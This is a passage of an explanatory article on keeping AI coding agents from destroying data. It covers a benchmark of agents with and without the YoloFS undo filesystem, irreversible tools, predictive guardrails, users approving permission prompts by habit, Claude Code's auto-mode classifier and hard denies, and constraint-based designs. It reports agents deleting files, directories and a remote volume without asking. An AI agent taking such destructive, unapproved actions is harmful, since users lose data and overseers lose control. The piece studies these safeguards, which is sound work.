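| Agent | Undid the damage itself | Left it staged for the user | Asked the user first | Let the damage happen | Failed to run the command |
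|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Codex asked every time because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its question showed the command but not the hidden damage, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

The eight corrections are impressive because the same agent, without YoloFS, let nearly all of this damage happen. YoloFS didn't change the agent's objective. It only gave the agent a list of what had changed and a way to undo it. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. For instance, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected these changes, but a program stood in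 for the user, so the test didn't measure how often a real person would have done so. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much harder to spot among thousands of changes.

YoloFS also interrupted users less. On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). Codex also needed only 0.4, because of its sandbox. YoloFS added little overhead, with reading and writing speeds within 2% of an ordinary filesystem's. Accepting more than 100,000 changed files at the end of a large programming job took 3.5 seconds longer.

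### Beyond the local disk

YoloFS would have staged the deletion of Shumer's home directory, but it could not have helped PocketOS, where the agent deleted the volume through a web request. YoloFS does not cover remote databases, sent messages or other companies' services. *Parallax* has the same limit, and recommends that a person approve irreversible actions on external systems.

Snapshots and backups seem unable to undo much of what agents can do. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol. They rated 203 as having some effect and classed 115 of those as irreversible. The irreversible class includes any message to outsiders, even one the sender can delete, because people may already have read it.

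Some actions can't be exactly reversed but have a tolerable remedy. *Revisable by Design* gives the examples of sending a correction after a mistaken email and paying a fee to cancel a ticket. A finite penalty can include the fee, whereas under an absolute rule somebody has to decide whether a remedied mistake still counts as a loss. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work through graphical interfaces, marks the steps that an undo can't reverse, so that users don't assume everything is reversible.

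A system that can't hold changes back could try to predict them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a model forecast each action's consequences and blocked actions that looked unsafe. In office-style digital workflows, this raised the safety scores of all four agents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. But three of them completed less of their work, and the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens on average. In simulated household tasks, results were mixed. Some of the safety gains persisted even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider. YoloFS avoids the need for a forecast by showing the agent what a command has just done.

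### Asking a person

An approval step lets a person decide the trade-off, and that person may know what the data is worth and whether a copy exists. This only works if the person checks the request before approving it. When Anthropic described how it built auto mode, users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

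Users approve commands at a high rate, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them. The difference may be partly because most commands are harmless, but an experiment suggests that many people also approve commands by habit. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

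These figures count against the outcome rule, which has the agent ask a person whenever asking looks safest. Each request gives less protection as the agent asks more often. If the person refuses only 13.6% of bad deletions, asking and then deleting on the build server carries a 0.086% risk of destroying the only copy, instead of the zero risk assumed for asking. That is about 86 times the risk of copying first.

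The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and people are probably more careful with their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the alternative. But its evidence from real use also favors auto mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, however. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

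Requiring approval for every file change and command also prevents users from starting a large task and walking away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. Many people turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

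An agent needn't ask before making a change it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested how many questions this avoids, using recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions. A simple rule that asks before any change would have asked 1,895 times, and a gate based on reversibility 1,904 times. Saving copies beforehand avoided just one of those questions, because the sessions contained few file changes that the system could save and restore. Recovery probably avoids more questions in programming, where most of the work is on files.

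### Filtering first, then weighing

Designers can also combine the two objectives. Zhou, Chen and He's proposal for contextual optimisation first removes every action that breaks a constraint, then picks the best of the rest. In simplified notation, if $C_j(a) = 1$ means that action $a$ satisfies constraint $j$, the rule is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}} = \{a : C_j(a) = 1 \text{ for every active } j\}, \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}} U(a).$$

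If $U$ is task value minus a finite penalty, the agent still weighs differences in risk when it chooses among the permitted actions. On the build server, a constraint might forbid deleting anything without a copy. The agent then can't delete the directory immediately, so it copies the directory first, because copying still scores higher than asking. The constraint protects the directory even if the agent badly underestimates the chance that it holds anything valuable, and the finite penalty keeps the agent from asking all the time.

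Zhou and colleagues also prove that an agent can choose wrongly if it only weighs scores for usefulness and risk. Suppose it can delete old logs or archive them, and each option's scores stay the same from day to day. The company normally wants the logs deleted, but on Tuesday a court orders it to keep them. If the scores don't reflect the order, any set of weights ranks the options the same way before and after it, so the agent is wrong in one of the two cases. Telling the agent about the order fixes this. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can work once it includes such facts, so the proof is not an argument against finite penalties in general.

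A similar design reserves an absolute rule for a short list of actions and weighs everything else. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to this. It blocks data leaks unconditionally, under a type of rule Anthropic calls a "hard deny", and organisations can add their own. A classifier assesses other risky actions case by case. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, it now also receives information on whether there is uncommitted work to lose. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

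*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) lets agents do anything in a sandbox from which they can't cause the specified catastrophe, such as a copy of a project with no network access. Only actions outside the sandbox count against a cumulative risk budget, each by an upper bound on its probability of causing the catastrophe. An agent shares this budget with all the subagents it creates, so creating more of them doesn't increase it. The system still needs trustworthy bounds on very small risks.

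### What people still have to decide

In all these designs, somebody has to write the list, set the limit and decide who may override them. Zhou and colleagues warn that constraints block harmless requests when too broad and miss dangerous cases when too narrow, and that a system for choosing constraints may fail on unfamiliar tasks. They leave open who should have the authority to set the constraints. Even a hard deny in Claude Code binds only the agent in auto mode, since a user can leave that mode or run the command by hand. That seems right for the user's own files, but on a shared server it lets one person remove everyone else's protection.

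Being able to undo mistakes easily may also make people and agents less careful. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) suggest that if automatic recovery becomes cheap and reliable, developers will have less reason to build good checks of what the user wanted. They haven't tested this hypothesis.

An agent with a finite penalty takes more risk when it believes a deletion can be undone. With a penalty of 50,000 points for permanent loss and no undo, it deletes without first making a copy only if the chance of destroying the sole copy is below about 0.06%. If it believes that an undo works 95% of the time, it accepts a chance of up to 1.2%. That is sensible if the belief is correct. But if the undo works only half the time, a deletion at that limit has a 0.6% chance of permanent loss, so the agent accepts an expected loss of 300 points to gain 30.

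The agent should therefore rely on an undo only after confirmation that it exists. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the system must confirm that it has saved the earlier state before the action runs. Otherwise, it treats the action as if there were no copy. A company can also practise restoring its backups to learn how often that works and how long it takes. Or the designer can leave the undo out of the agent's calculation. The agent then stays as careful as it would be without an undo and completes somewhat less work, but the undo is still available for the mistakes it makes anyway.
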